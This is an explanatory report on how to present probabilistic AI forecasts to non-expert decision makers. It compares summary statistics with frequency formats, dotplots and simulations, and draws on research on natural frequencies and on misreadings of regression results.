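# Presenting probabilistic AI forecasts to non-expert decision makers: frequency formats versus summary statistics

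## What does a probabilistic AI forecast say, and in what forms can it be shown?

A probabilistic forecast lists the outcomes that a forecaster thinks possible and gives each a probability. This list is called the forecast distribution. In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), the outcomes are often dates, such as the year in which AI systems can first do some job as well as a trained person. Sometimes there are only two outcomes, such as AI causing or not causing a catastrophe before 2100. A forecaster can publish a summary statistic, which is one or a few numbers that summarize the distribution, such as a median year, a 90% interval or a percentage. A forecaster can also use a frequency format, which expresses probability as a count of cases, such as 20 of 100 possible futures, a chart of dots to count or a series of simulated outcomes.

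Many of the people who have to act on such forecasts have no statistical training. A ministry official, for example, might find a forecast about AI in a briefing and have to decide whether to start drafting a rule that will take about four years to finish. It is hard to predict how well she will understand the numbers. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2010 survey of the American and German public in which 20% of respondents could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. Almost 30% could not pick the largest risk from 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, where a larger second number means a smaller risk. The survey did not test officials, who may well do better, but the second result is a reason not to assume that counts are always easier to understand than percentages.

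Some evidence favors showing people a forecast's probabilities over recommending an action. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people with a virtual budget decided when to salt roads. Those who saw probabilities made better decisions than those who were told the best action outright. Kay and colleagues suspect that people stop trusting advice after a few precautions turn out to be unnecessary, but that a probability lets them see why the precautions made sense.

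### One forecast, twenty futures

Suppose that the official's forecast concerns a single event and consists of 20 equally likely futures. (The numbers are invented.)

| Period | Futures in which the event happens | Running total | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 5 | 5 | 25% |
| 2031 to 2036 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 2037 to 2060 | 6 | 16 | 80% |
| 2061 to 2100 | 0 | 16 | 80% |
| Not by 2100 | 4 | – | – |

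Some of the formats below need a year for each future, so this example uses the sixteen dates 2027, 2028, 2029 (twice), 2030, 2031, 2032, 2033, 2035, 2036, 2038, 2041, 2045, 2050, 2055 and 2060.

The median is 2036, the year by which the event has happened in half of the 20 futures. There is no 90th percentile year, because the event would have to happen in 18 futures and it happens in only 16 before the forecast ends. There is no mean year either, because a mean requires a date from every future and four have none. The mean of the other 16 dates is 2037, but that is only the average date if the event happens this century.

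The shortest way to brief the official is to give a median with an interval: "2036, with a 50% interval from 2030 to 2055". This is correct, but it doesn't show her that the event does not happen by 2100 in a fifth of the futures, since those lie outside the middle half. An 80% interval would run from 2028 to no date at all, so whether she learns of those futures depends on which interval she is given. An interval drawn as a bar can also mislead, because some readers take every point along an error bar to be equally probable, according to earlier research cited in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015). Here, five futures fall in the six years from 2031 to 2036, while another five are spread over the nineteen years from 2037 to 2055.

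A cumulative curve plots the probability that the event has happened by each year. For this forecast, it rises to 25% in 2030, 50% in 2036 and 80% in 2060, then stays flat to the edge of the chart. The official can read off the probability for any year, and the gap between the flat line and 100% represents the four futures in which the event never happens. Kay and colleagues report an older finding, by Ibrekk and Morgan, that participants were unfamiliar with cumulative curves and had particular trouble estimating a mean from them. The trouble with means doesn't matter when the forecast has no mean. A density plot instead shows probability as the area under a curve. This is awkward for an event that may never happen, because the area for this forecast can hold only 80% of the probability and the designer has to show the remaining 20% somewhere else.

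Both curves show the whole distribution, but neither is a frequency format. The simplest frequency format is a sentence of counts, such as "In 5 of 20 equally likely futures the event happens by 2030, in 10 by 2036 and in 16 by 2060; in 4 it has not happened by 2100." Bhatt and colleagues recommend keeping the same denominator throughout and preferring powers of ten, which would turn these counts into 25, 50, 80 and 20 out of 100. An icon array shows such counts as a picture, with one symbol for each case and a different colour for those in which the event happens. It suits a forecast with two outcomes, such as catastrophe or no catastrophe.

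Natural frequencies are a stricter kind of count. They come from one population and reflect the base rate (how common something is to begin with), as in "80 of the 1,030 people who test positive". Suppose 2030 has passed without the event. Fifteen of the twenty futures remain, and the event happens by 2036 in five of them, so its chance is 5 out of 15. An official with only the percentages would have to calculate (50 − 25) / (100 − 25) to get the same one third.

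A quantile dotplot divides the distribution into equally likely outcomes and draws each as one dot above its date, stacking dots that fall close together. Kay and colleagues, who introduced it, chose points evenly spaced in probability so that the same forecast always gives the same picture, whereas two random samples from one forecast can look quite different. Their readers were bus passengers, who could decide how often they were willing to miss the bus and count that many dots from the left. Similarly, if the official accepts being too late in 5 futures out of 20, she counts five dots and reaches 2030, the deadline for her rule. The four undated futures need a separate stack labelled "not by 2100".

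A dotplot with 20 dots is quick to count, but it can't show a probability below 5%, so it can't be used for very small risks. With 100 dots, people's estimates varied about as much as with a density plot, and Kay and colleagues think people had stopped counting and were judging area. Readers also need an explanation of the dotplot. Participants in the first pilot of *From Delays to Densities* (2024) found it fuzzier than a density plot, but those in a second pilot, who had read an explanation, ranked it as the more concrete of the two.

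A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one random draw from the distribution. The official would see 2041, then 2029, then "not by 2100", then 2033. She doesn't need to know how to read dots or curves, but she has to tally the frames in her head, and a short viewing can mislead her. "Not by 2100" has a 20% chance of appearing in each frame, so the chance that it appears in none of ten frames is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. In the experiment by Hullman, Resnick and Adar, the frames changed every 400 milliseconds and the median number displayed was 89. After 89 frames of this forecast, even a viewer who counted perfectly would typically be about 4 percentage points off the true 20%. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) describes a variant that avoids this problem by animating the same 20 evenly spaced outcomes as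 its dotplot, where each dot stood for a 5% chance.

The animation can show two uncertain dates together. If the official also has a forecast of when her rule will take effect, each frame can contain both dates, and she can count how often the rule comes first. She cannot work this out from two separate medians, because the two dates may depend on each other.

In a simulation that the reader runs, the model returns one possible future each time the official presses a button. Learning a distribution this way is called simulated experience. The draws may be identical to the frames of an animation, but she asks for them, decides when to stop and, in some versions, changes the assumptions. Busy people may not use the controls. When Hullman, Resnick and Adar let viewers pause an animation and step through it, 35% did so on the first question screen, but an average of only about 10% did on later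 screens.

These formats differ in how much of the distribution they show and in whether they express probability as a count. "20%" and "20 of 100" give the same information, but a dotplot gives more information than a median. If readers do better with the dotplot, the reason may be the dots or just the extra information. A cumulative curve is a useful control because it also shows the full distribution but doesn't use counts.

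### Showing a forecast and asking for one

Presentation format is how a finished forecast is shown to its reader, and elicitation format is how a person is asked to state a forecast. A survey of AI experts might ask for the year by which the event has an even chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by 2036. A perfectly consistent expert who held the forecast above would answer 2036 to the first question and 50% to the second. Real experts may not be so consistent, and part of the evidence specific to AI concerns only how the question affects the expert's answer. That evidence is relevant to how much weight the official should give the number, but it does not settle whether she would understand the number better as a median or as dots.

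Every experiment on presentation also involves elicitation, because the experimenter has to ask participants what they understood. In *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone*, Hullman (2016) criticizes researchers for paying relatively little attention to how they ask. Kay and colleagues were careful to spare participants from converting the number of dots on the screen. Their response slider showed the chosen chance as three equivalent fractions, such as 20/100, 10/50 and 4/20. Hullman, Resnick and Adar asked everyone for a number of times out of 100, including people who had seen only error bars. This may have helped those people by prompting them to think in counts, or it may have required a conversion that viewers of the animation did not have to make.

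### Four ways a format can be better

One format can beat another on the accuracy of readers' inferences, the quality of their decisions, the match between their confidence and their accuracy, or their preference. *In Pursuit of Error* (Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) surveys 86 studies, published between 1987 and 2018, of charts that show uncertainty. It identifies 372 separate paths from a research question to an analysed measurement. The aim was accuracy in 36% of these paths, satisfaction in 10.2%, decision quality in 3.8%, and the match between confidence and accuracy in 1.3%. Many of the tasks came from maps, medicine and weather, and AI forecasting is not among the fields the paper lists.

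Accuracy here means reading the forecast correctly. If the forecast gives the event a 25% chance by 2030 and an official reports 25%, the official's inference is accurate, even if the forecast later proves badly wrong. Researchers usually score the gap between a participant's answer and the distribution behind the chart. Kay and colleagues split that gap into bias, which is consistent error in one direction, and variance, which is inconsistency among the answers. They care more about variance because they think people can learn to correct for bias. Their argument assumes that people use such forecasts repeatedly, as bus passengers do, but the official probably does not.

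To measure decision quality, a study has to give people a choice in which they can gain or lose something. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had participants choose when to walk to a bus stop. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins for each minute of television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute spent waiting. The researchers scored each choice by the payoff it would bring on average, as a share of the best possible average, regardless of whether the participant caught that particular bus. By the same standard, an official who has her rule ready in 2030 has not decided badly just because the event arrives in 2055.

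Someone who reads a forecast more accurately won't necessarily make a better decision. Suppose the rule is worth drafting whenever the chance of the event by 2030 exceeds 10%. An official who misreads 25% as 15% still makes the right choice, while one who reads 25% correctly may not know whether it is high enough to act on. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) compared the two skills directly by giving people the same charts with either a judgement task or a decision task. Bhatt and colleagues report, from research on effect sizes, that the best charts for understanding an effect may not be the best for deciding what to do about it.

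Confidence is the hardest of the four to score, because more of it is an improvement only when the answers warrant it. Hullman, Resnick and Adar chose not to measure it because no single answer has a correct amount of confidence. Kay and colleagues measured it on a scale of 0 to 100. Average confidence was highest with the 20-dot chart, at 81, followed by the 100-dot chart, at 73. With the 20-dot chart, people who were more confident also tended to make smaller errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.18). There was no such link with the other charts.

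In the same experiment, participants gave the most consistent estimates with the 20-dot chart, and their confidence best matched their accuracy, but they found the density plot more attractive. Kay and colleagues recommended either chart. A ministry that chose its briefing charts by asking officials which they liked could easily end up with the density plot.

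## Do natural frequencies help people reason about conditional probabilities?

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true, such as the chance that a woman has cancer given that her test was positive. People easily confuse it with its reverse, the chance of a positive test given cancer, and the two can differ greatly. The best experimental support for natural frequencies comes from problems of this kind. AI forecasts can also be conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a dangerous capability is close if a certain warning sign appears.

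### The mammography problem in both formats

*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example. Among women in a certain age group who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The chance of a positive mammogram is 80% for a woman with cancer and 9.6% for a woman without it. The task is to work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer.

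When Eddy put a problem like this to 100 physicians in a 1982 study, 95 of them answered between 70% and 80%, according to Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. Eddy thought that they had confused the chance of cancer given a positive test with the chance of a positive test given cancer. The correct answer comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

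P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 7.8%

To calculate the answer from the percentages, a reader has to work out that 99% of the women do not have cancer, multiply 0.80 by 0.01, multiply 0.096 by 0.99, add the two products, and divide the first product by the sum.

In natural frequencies, the problem starts with 10,000 women. Of these, 100 have cancer, and 80 of the 100 have a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 have a positive mammogram. So 80 of the 1,030 women with a positive result have cancer, which is again about 7.8%. Whoever wrote the problem has already done the subtraction and both multiplications to get 80 and 950, so the reader only has to add these two numbers and divide 80 by the total. She can also ignore the base rate of 1% because the counts already include it. If cancer were twice as common, the problem would list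 160 women with cancer and a positive mammogram instead of 80.

This works only because all the counts come from the same 10,000 women. The statement "80 of 100 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of 1,000 women without it" also uses counts, but the two groups are not in their true proportions, so the reader still has to account for the base rate. Replacing every percent sign in a briefing with "out of 100" therefore leaves the reader with just as many steps.

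### How much do people improve?

In the first major experiments, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage published in 1995, 48% of participants answered correctly with frequencies and 22% with probabilities (Cui, Lo and Liu, 2023, *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*). In a later meta-analysis of 226 performance estimates from 35 articles, McDowell and Jacobs found much lower averages of 24% correct with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Natural frequencies thus raised the average success rate sixfold, but about three quarters of people still got the problem wrong.

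Visual aids help about as much as natural frequencies do. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, visual aids raised accuracy from 4% to 26% with probabilities and from 24% to 47% with natural frequencies. People given probabilities with a visual aid did about as well as those given natural frequencies without one, and more than half of the people given both natural frequencies and a visual aid still answered incorrectly.

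Most of this research does not involve people like the official, but some of it comes fairly close. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports correct answers in 170 of 438 cases (38.8%) with natural frequencies and 87 of 442 (19.7%) with percentages. In an experiment that Hoffrage and colleagues describe, 16 of 24 experienced physicians solved a cancer screening problem when given natural frequencies, while only 1 of 24 did so, or came close, when given conditional probabilities.

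In a much-cited result, correct answers among 160 gynaecologists rose from 21% to 87% after they had learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies, as *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* explains. Hoffrage and colleagues present this gain as the difference between the two formats, but it includes the effect of training, so a ministry could not expect the same from rewording its briefings.

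Natural frequencies also seem to help with harder problems. Hoffrage and colleagues gave medical students problems with two tests, three tests, three possible test results, or three possible diagnoses. Natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers by an average of 37 percentage points across these four kinds of problem. This is relevant to AI forecasts because an official would usually have more than one warning sign to consider.

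### Why do counts help?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offer an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people encountered events one at a time and could keep a rough count of them, whereas percentages are a recent invention. On this view, a mind can be good at Bayesian reasoning and still fail with percentages, much as a calculator built for Arabic numerals fails with Roman ones. Cosmides and Tooby went further, proposing that people have evolved mechanisms that take frequencies as input and produce them as output.

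Defenders of the nested sets account think people reason better when they can see which group is part of which. For example, the 80 women with cancer and a positive test are part of the 100 with cancer, who are part of the 10,000. Counts show this, but a diagram or a better sentence might too. People may also do better with counts simply because they have less arithmetic to do. Ayal and Beyth-Marom found that accuracy fell as a problem required more mental steps, and rose when the form of the question matched the form of the data.

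Teaching some people with counts and others without can help distinguish these explanations. Fenwick and colleagues describe a training study by Sirota and others in which some students learned from problems worded as chances and others from problems worded as frequencies. Both groups had visual aids. Students answered 64–74% of problems correctly after the training and about 55% a week later. The analysis favoured the hypothesis that the two groups did not differ, which is some evidence against a special mechanism for counts.

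An older training study seems more favourable to the evolutionary account. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to put numbers into Bayes' rule and others to draw grids or trees of natural frequencies. Right after training, accuracy was about 60% for the formula group and 75–90% for the drawing group. Five weeks later, the formula group had dropped to about 20%, while the drawing group had kept its accuracy. However, the drawing group had learned both to draw pictures and to use counts, so the study can't show which made the difference. When the researchers offered a bonus, people who had learned the formula also stayed at around 70%, and some said in interviews that they had practised for it.

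The evidence on pictures is mixed. If people have evolved to count individual objects, realistic little figures should help more than abstract shapes, but Sirota and others found no sign of this in two experiments. Cui and colleagues cite several studies in which icon arrays helped more than Venn circles or squares divided into areas. This fits the evolutionary account, since icons can be counted, but the icons could also have helped because counting is easier than judging an area.

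A joint probability is the chance that two things are both true, such as a woman having cancer and testing positive. Joint probabilities provide a sharper test of whether people have a general talent for frequencies, because such a talent should help here too. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, found no general advantage for counts, and the better format depended on the diagram. In one earlier experiment that they cite, 78% of answers were correct when a two-by-two table contained probabilities and 52% when it contained counts. With a double tree diagram, 16% were correct with probabilities and 48% with counts.

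The number of steps explains this fairly well. A table of probabilities already contains the joint probability, so the reader only has to find it. In a table of counts, she has to find both the cell and the total and combine them, so counts no longer save work and lose their advantage.

Visible sets and simpler arithmetic therefore seem to explain more of the evidence than an evolved preference for frequencies does. Choosing between the first two explanations is harder, because a display that makes the groups visible usually saves steps too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage have replied that their 1995 paper already contained both ideas and that their critics often tested frequencies in general instead of natural frequencies. This reply is reasonable, but in making it they give up much of what made the evolutionary account distinctive. A general talent for frequencies would be a reason to use counts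 everywhere in a briefing, whereas the other two explanations support using them only where they reveal a group or remove a calculation.

### Who still gets the answer wrong?

Fenwick and colleagues think the debate has paid too little attention to the people who succeed. They propose that people learn a set of strategies and choose between them according to the problem, and that natural frequencies mainly help novices reach a strategy that works. They cite work by Woike and others, who compared more than 10,000 answers to probability problems with the answers that six rules would produce. The rules were Bayes' rule and five faulty shortcuts, such as answering with the base rate alone. Together they matched about 64% of the answers, which means that many wrong answers come from a consistent method rather than random guessing.

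Prior knowledge also changes which format suits a person. In a study of South Korean medical students by Kim and others, accuracy after training was about 86% whether students learned frequency trees or the formula. Students without earlier instruction gained more from frequencies, while those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it. An economist in the ministry may therefore need counts less than her colleagues do. But the proposal by Fenwick and colleagues is mostly a research plan, and they base their claim that mathematical experts do well across difficult probability formats on their own manuscript, which was still in preparation.

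Familiar methods can also keep people from benefiting from natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, gave 180 university students one problem in each format and asked them to write down their calculations. The problems given in counts asked for a "proportion", which students could state as counts or as a probability. Students converted the counts back into probabilities in 49% of these problems, and only 9% of those attempts were correct, compared with 61% when students kept the counts.

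The students chose their own method, so the gap between 61% and 9% might partly reflect differences between the students who chose each one. Weber and colleagues have some evidence against this. The students preparing to teach at academic secondary schools, who had more mathematical training, solved 50% of the problems while the others solved 21%, but the two groups used counts about equally often (32% and 35%). Most of the sample were future mathematics teachers, and Weber and colleagues suspect that years of school practice with probabilities had made converting counts to probabilities a habit. Officials with less mathematical training may have a weaker habit, but this study can't show that. A writer can at least avoid prompting the conversion by phrasing both the forecast and the question in counts: "Of the 26 futures with a warning, in how many does the capability arrive?"

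Natural frequencies simplify the arithmetic, but it still takes some attention. In *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2020) divided 72 students into two groups of 36 by their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Natural frequencies significantly improved the scores of the group with high working memory but not those of the other group. In a second experiment, with 124 students, some had to remember a string of letters while they solved the problems. The advantage of natural frequencies remained when they only had to recognize the letters afterwards, but was no longer significant when they had to recall them. With groups this small, the experiments could have missed a modest effect. Still, it would be unwise to expect natural frequencies to help much when an official hears them once in a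 meeting and has to remember them.

### A warning sign in an AI forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a dangerous AI capability a 10% chance of arriving within two years. A certain warning sign has an 80% chance of appearing if the capability is going to arrive in that time, and a 20% chance if it is not. (These numbers are invented.) If the sign appears, an official who makes the same mistake as Eddy's physicians will conclude that the capability is about 80% likely to arrive within two years.

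In natural frequency format, the forecast is that the capability arrives within two years in 10 of 100 futures. The warning sign appears in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90.

| | Capability arrives within two years | Capability does not arrive within two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| No warning sign | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The sign appears in 26 futures, and the capability follows in 8 of them, or 31%. That is about three times the original 10% risk, but the warning is still more likely to be false than true. In the second row, where the sign does not appear, the capability arrives in 2 of 74 futures, so the risk drops from 10% to about 3%.

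One disadvantage of building the base rate into the counts is that an official who thinks the forecaster's 10% is too high can't change it without recalculating every number in the table. With a base rate of 5%, the sign would appear in 4 of 5 futures with the capability and 19 of 95 without it, and only 4 of 23 warnings (17%) would be true. When officials are likely to disagree about the base rate, a briefing could show two tables.

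The Forecasting Research Institute has collected conditional forecasts about AI using conditional trees. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines these as diagrams in which each node is a possible event and each connection gives the factor by which one event changes the chance of the next. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

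One question asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from using their money, voting, moving freely or going online. If this happened, the experts would raise their average estimate of extinction risk from 17% to roughly 32%, a factor of 1.9. The eight superforecasters, whose average was 0.25%, would raise theirs by a factor of 13. This increase came almost entirely from one person, who would go from 0.1% to 10%, while the others would on average hardly change their forecasts. Only five experts answered this question, and all these forecasts date from 2023 or 2024, so although they show that conditional forecasts exist, they are not a guide to the present risk.

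In the conditional trees, unlike in the mammography problem, the forecasters stated the chance of extinction given each event directly, so a reader who wants that number doesn't need Bayes' rule and has little to gain from counts. Counts become useful when she wants to know how likely it is that an event happened, given extinction. In a later survey, seven superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that two things would both happen: experts would judge extinction-level pathogens to be feasible soon and at low cost, and AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people without an effective global response. If both happened, their average estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%.

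As frequencies, both events occur in 282 of 10,000 futures, and about 18 of those end in extinction. Across all 10,000 futures, 94 end in extinction, so in roughly four fifths of those 94, at least one of the two warning events never occurs. An official could easily miss this in the percentages, and it would matter if she planned to wait for both events before acting.

A plain timeline has no such structure. "A 20% chance by 2030" and "20 of 100 futures by 2030" each contain one number, so the official doesn't have to combine a base rate with a false-alarm rate or find a subgroup. She can read the answer directly from either format, so the rise from 4% to 24% gives her no reason to prefer the second. The exception is when she has to update the timeline herself, as in the earlier example where 2030 passes without the event and 15 of the 20 futures remain. Otherwise, support for using counts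 in a timeline has to come from other evidence, such as experiments with frequency-based charts or with very small risks.

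## Do people judge outcomes better after seeing simulations than after reading statistics?

People can understand every number in a statistical summary and still expect outcomes to be far more predictable than they are. Some of the best evidence comes from academic economists, many of whom use such summaries in their own work. Emre Soyer and Robin Hogarth collected this evidence and later proposed that forecasters let readers draw simulated outcomes from a model.

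### What did the economists get wrong?

Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, asked economists to interpret a regression, a method that fits a line through data to predict one quantity from another. In their made-up example, the line linked a payoff, Y, to the amount of some costly action, X. A real decision of this kind might be whether to spend another year at school, given its likely effect on earnings. The example had 1,000 observations, and Soyer and Hogarth laid out the results in a table like those in economics journals. The fitted line was:

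Y = 0.32 + 1.001X + e

Each extra unit of X raises the payoff by about one unit on average. The standard error of this estimate, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true average effect, was 0.033. The last term, e, is the part of an individual payoff that X does not predict. The table did not give its size, but the economists could calculate it from the standard deviation of Y (a measure of its spread), which was 40.78, and R² (the share of the variation in Y that X accounts for), which was 0.50.

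Standard deviation of e = √(40.78² × (1 − 0.50)) ≈ 29

The economists then had to answer four questions:

1. What is the smallest X that gives a person a 95% chance of a positive payoff? (About 47.)
2. What is the smallest X that gives a 95% chance of a higher payoff than someone with X = 0? (About 67.)
3. If X = 1, what is the chance that the payoff exceeds 0.936, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the effect of X? (51%.)
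4. If X = 1, what is the chance that the payoff exceeds 1.001, the estimated effect itself? (50%.)

For the first question, the average payoff has to be high enough that only 5% of individual payoffs fall below zero. In a normal distribution, 5% of outcomes are more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the average payoff has to be 1.645 × 29, or about 48, which requires an X of about 47. The second answer is higher because the other person's payoff also varies, which raises the standard deviation of the difference between the two payoffs to √(29² + 29²), or about 41.

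The survey had six versions. Three used the data above and three used noisier data, with an R² of 0.25 and a standard deviation of e of 51. For the noisier data, the correct answers to the first two questions were about 82 and 116. For each set of data, one group saw the usual statistics, another saw those statistics plus the standard deviation of e and a scatterplot (a chart with a point for every observation), and a third saw only the scatterplot.

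| What the economists saw | R² | Question 1: answered below 10 (wrong) | Question 2: answered below 10 (wrong) | Question 3: answered above 80% (wrong) | Question 4: answered about 50% (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 0.50 | 72% | 68% | 60% | 84% |
| Statistics | 0.25 | 67% | 70% | 63% | 88% |
| Statistics and scatterplot | 0.50 | 61% | 67% | 63% | 93% |
| Statistics and scatterplot | 0.25 | 41% | 47% | 49% | 84% |
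| Scatterplot only | 0.50 | 3% | 3% | 9% | 91% |
| Scatterplot only | 0.25 | 7% | 15% | 7% | 93% |

With the usual statistics and the less noisy data, 72% of the economists thought that an X below 10 would give a 95% chance of a positive payoff, but an X of 10 gives only about 64%. Most of them thought that any small positive X would be enough, but an X of 1 gives only 52%. The answers were almost the same with the noisier data, although the X needed was much higher.

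Soyer and Hogarth concluded that adding the scatterplot did not help much. This is true of the less noisy data, but with the noisier data the share of answers below 10 to the first question fell from 67% to 41%, a statistically significant drop. Still, about four in ten economists made a large error even when they saw both the scatterplot and the standard deviation.

Almost none of the economists who saw only the scatterplot made this error. This group took about 6 minutes on average, compared with about 11 for those who saw only statistics. But most of them, including some of the most accurate, complained that they could not work out the answers without the coefficients and had only guessed. Economists who had the coefficients seem to have relied on them and paid little attention to the plot.

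Soyer and Hogarth sent 3,013 requests to economists, of whom 777 opened the survey and 257 completed it, a response rate of 9%. These 257 may not be typical, so the 72% is a poor estimate of how many economists would make the mistake. The comparison between versions is more reliable, because Soyer and Hogarth gave different versions to successive people on each department's alphabetical list. However, only about 30% of those who opened a version with statistics alone finished it, compared with about 40% for the scatterplot alone. If some gave up because they found the statistics hard, the real difference between the formats could be larger than the table shows.

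Across the four versions with statistics, 35% of respondents answered correctly. Senior respondents and those who often used regression did no better. Specialists did better, but only 7 of 11 in statistics and 25 of 49 in econometrics answered correctly. A ministry therefore can't assume that its economists will read a table of results correctly for everyone else.

### Why is an average easier to predict than an outcome?

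The economists' mistake was to confuse inferential uncertainty with outcome variability. Inferential uncertainty is doubt about an estimated average, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Outcome variability is the spread of individual outcomes around the average, and more data do not remove it. In the survey, the first is the standard error of 0.033 and the second is the standard deviation of 29. They are related by a simple formula, in which 28.12 is the standard deviation of X:

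Standard error = 29 / (28.12 × √1,000) ≈ 0.033

With 100,000 observations instead of 1,000, the standard error would fall to about 0.003. An economist could then be almost certain of the average effect of X, but individual payoffs would still have a standard deviation of about 29, so a person would still need an X of about 47 to be 95% sure of a positive payoff.

The third question was a good test for this confusion. Someone who thought the only uncertainty was about the average effect would put the chance of a payoff above 0.936 at 97.5% or more, because only 2.5% of the probability lies below a 95% confidence interval. Most of the economists who saw statistics with the less noisy data answered above 80%. The fourth question could not detect the confusion, because someone who makes the mistake would still give the right answer, about 50%. The high scores on it show that people were paying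 attention, but not that they understood how much payoffs vary.

Reporting confidence intervals instead of significance tests does not solve this problem, because a confidence interval for an average does not show how much individual outcomes vary. Soyer and Hogarth gave the economists a confidence interval in the third question, and it misled most of those who saw statistics. Armstrong (2011), in *Illusions in Regression Analysis*, a commentary on the survey, nevertheless recommends confidence intervals over significance tests. He cites an experiment described by Cumming in which 95% of 57 researchers who thought in terms of confidence intervals interpreted a set of results correctly, compared with 40% of 55 who relied on significance levels. However, the researchers who thought in terms of intervals may have been better at statistics to begin with.

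Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023), in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, found a similar problem among medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. In three preregistered experiments, they randomly assigned people to see charts of the same findings that showed inferential uncertainty, outcome variability or both. People who saw only inferential uncertainty could greatly overestimate how well a treatment worked. Those who saw both judged the results more accurately, and their other impressions of the findings were, on average, unchanged.

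This result is more encouraging than the economists' survey, where many people still made mistakes when they had both kinds of information. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues put both kinds of uncertainty into a chart, whereas the economists had a table of coefficients beside a separate plot. The questions also differed. Zhang and colleagues asked people to judge the size and importance of an effect, which does not require calculating a 95% chance. Both studies support showing how much individual outcomes vary, and Zhang and colleagues' work suggests that a summary can do this without leaving out the uncertainty about the average.

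The same confusion could easily arise with an AI forecast. In an invented example, a survey of AI experts reports a median year of 2036 for some event, with a 95% confidence interval from 2034 to 2038. The interval estimates where the median would be if the researchers could ask every similar expert. It does not mean that the event has a 95% chance of happening between 2034 and 2038. If the experts' combined forecast is the 20 futures from the start of this report, only three of them have the event happening in those years. Surveying more experts would narrow the interval without making the date of the event any easier to predict.

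### What does a simulation do for the reader?

So many economists disliked working from the scatterplot alone that Soyer and Hogarth did not recommend it as a practical format. They suggested keeping the graphs and statistics and adding a link to a simulation where readers could enter a value of X and see the possible payoffs.

A person could use such a simulation to answer the first survey question by trial and error. She might start with an X of 10 and ask for 100 payoffs, of which about 36 would be negative. With an X of 30, about 15 would be negative, and with an X of 47, about 5. Because the number of negative payoffs varies between sets of 100, she might stop anywhere from about 43 to 54, but this is still much closer to the correct answer than the answers below 10 that most of the economists gave. She wouldn't need to know what a standard error is or how to calculate the standard deviation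 of e.

Hogarth and Soyer (2010), in *Experiencing simulated outcomes*, tested the use of simulated outcomes in two experiments. In the first, people with different levels of statistical training tried seven well-known probability problems, with and without simulated outcomes. This allowed comparisons between different people and between two answers from the same person. In the second, participants used a regression to make inferences for investment decisions. In both experiments, even people with no statistical background made accurate inferences after seeing simulated outcomes one after another, and many preferred this format.

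The seven problems included the Monty Hall problem, which shows why a simulation can help. A contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers her the chance to switch. Switching wins two times in three, because her first choice is wrong two times in three and switching then wins the prize. Many people think that switching makes no difference, because two doors remain.

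Someone who plays the Monty Hall game 90 times on a computer, switching every time, will win about 60 times. She can see that switching works without understanding why. If she played only nine games, she would have about a one in seven chance of losing more often than she won. People need more simulated draws to detect smaller differences, and a simulation that stops too soon can make them confident of the wrong answer.

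The seven also included conjunction problems, which ask for the chance that several things all happen. Suppose a rule has to pass five stages and has an 80% chance at each, regardless of what happened at the others. Its chance of passing all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. An official who knows only that each stage will probably go well may expect the rule to succeed. If she saw the final results of a few dozen simulated runs through all five stages, she would notice that the rule usually fails.

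In both examples, the computer does the part of the calculation that people find difficult, and the user only has to estimate how often something happens. Natural frequencies help for a similar reason, because the writer has already done the multiplication. The experiments therefore do not show that experience is always better than description. *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011), the published version of this research, frames the comparison as helpful experience versus a description that is hard to understand. A simulation helps much less when the description already states the answer clearly.

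This is the case with a plain AI timeline. For the earlier forecast of 20 futures, a forecaster can tell the official that the event has a 25% chance of happening by 2030. If she instead ran a simulation 20 times, the share of runs in which the event happened by 2030 would typically be off by about 10 percentage points.

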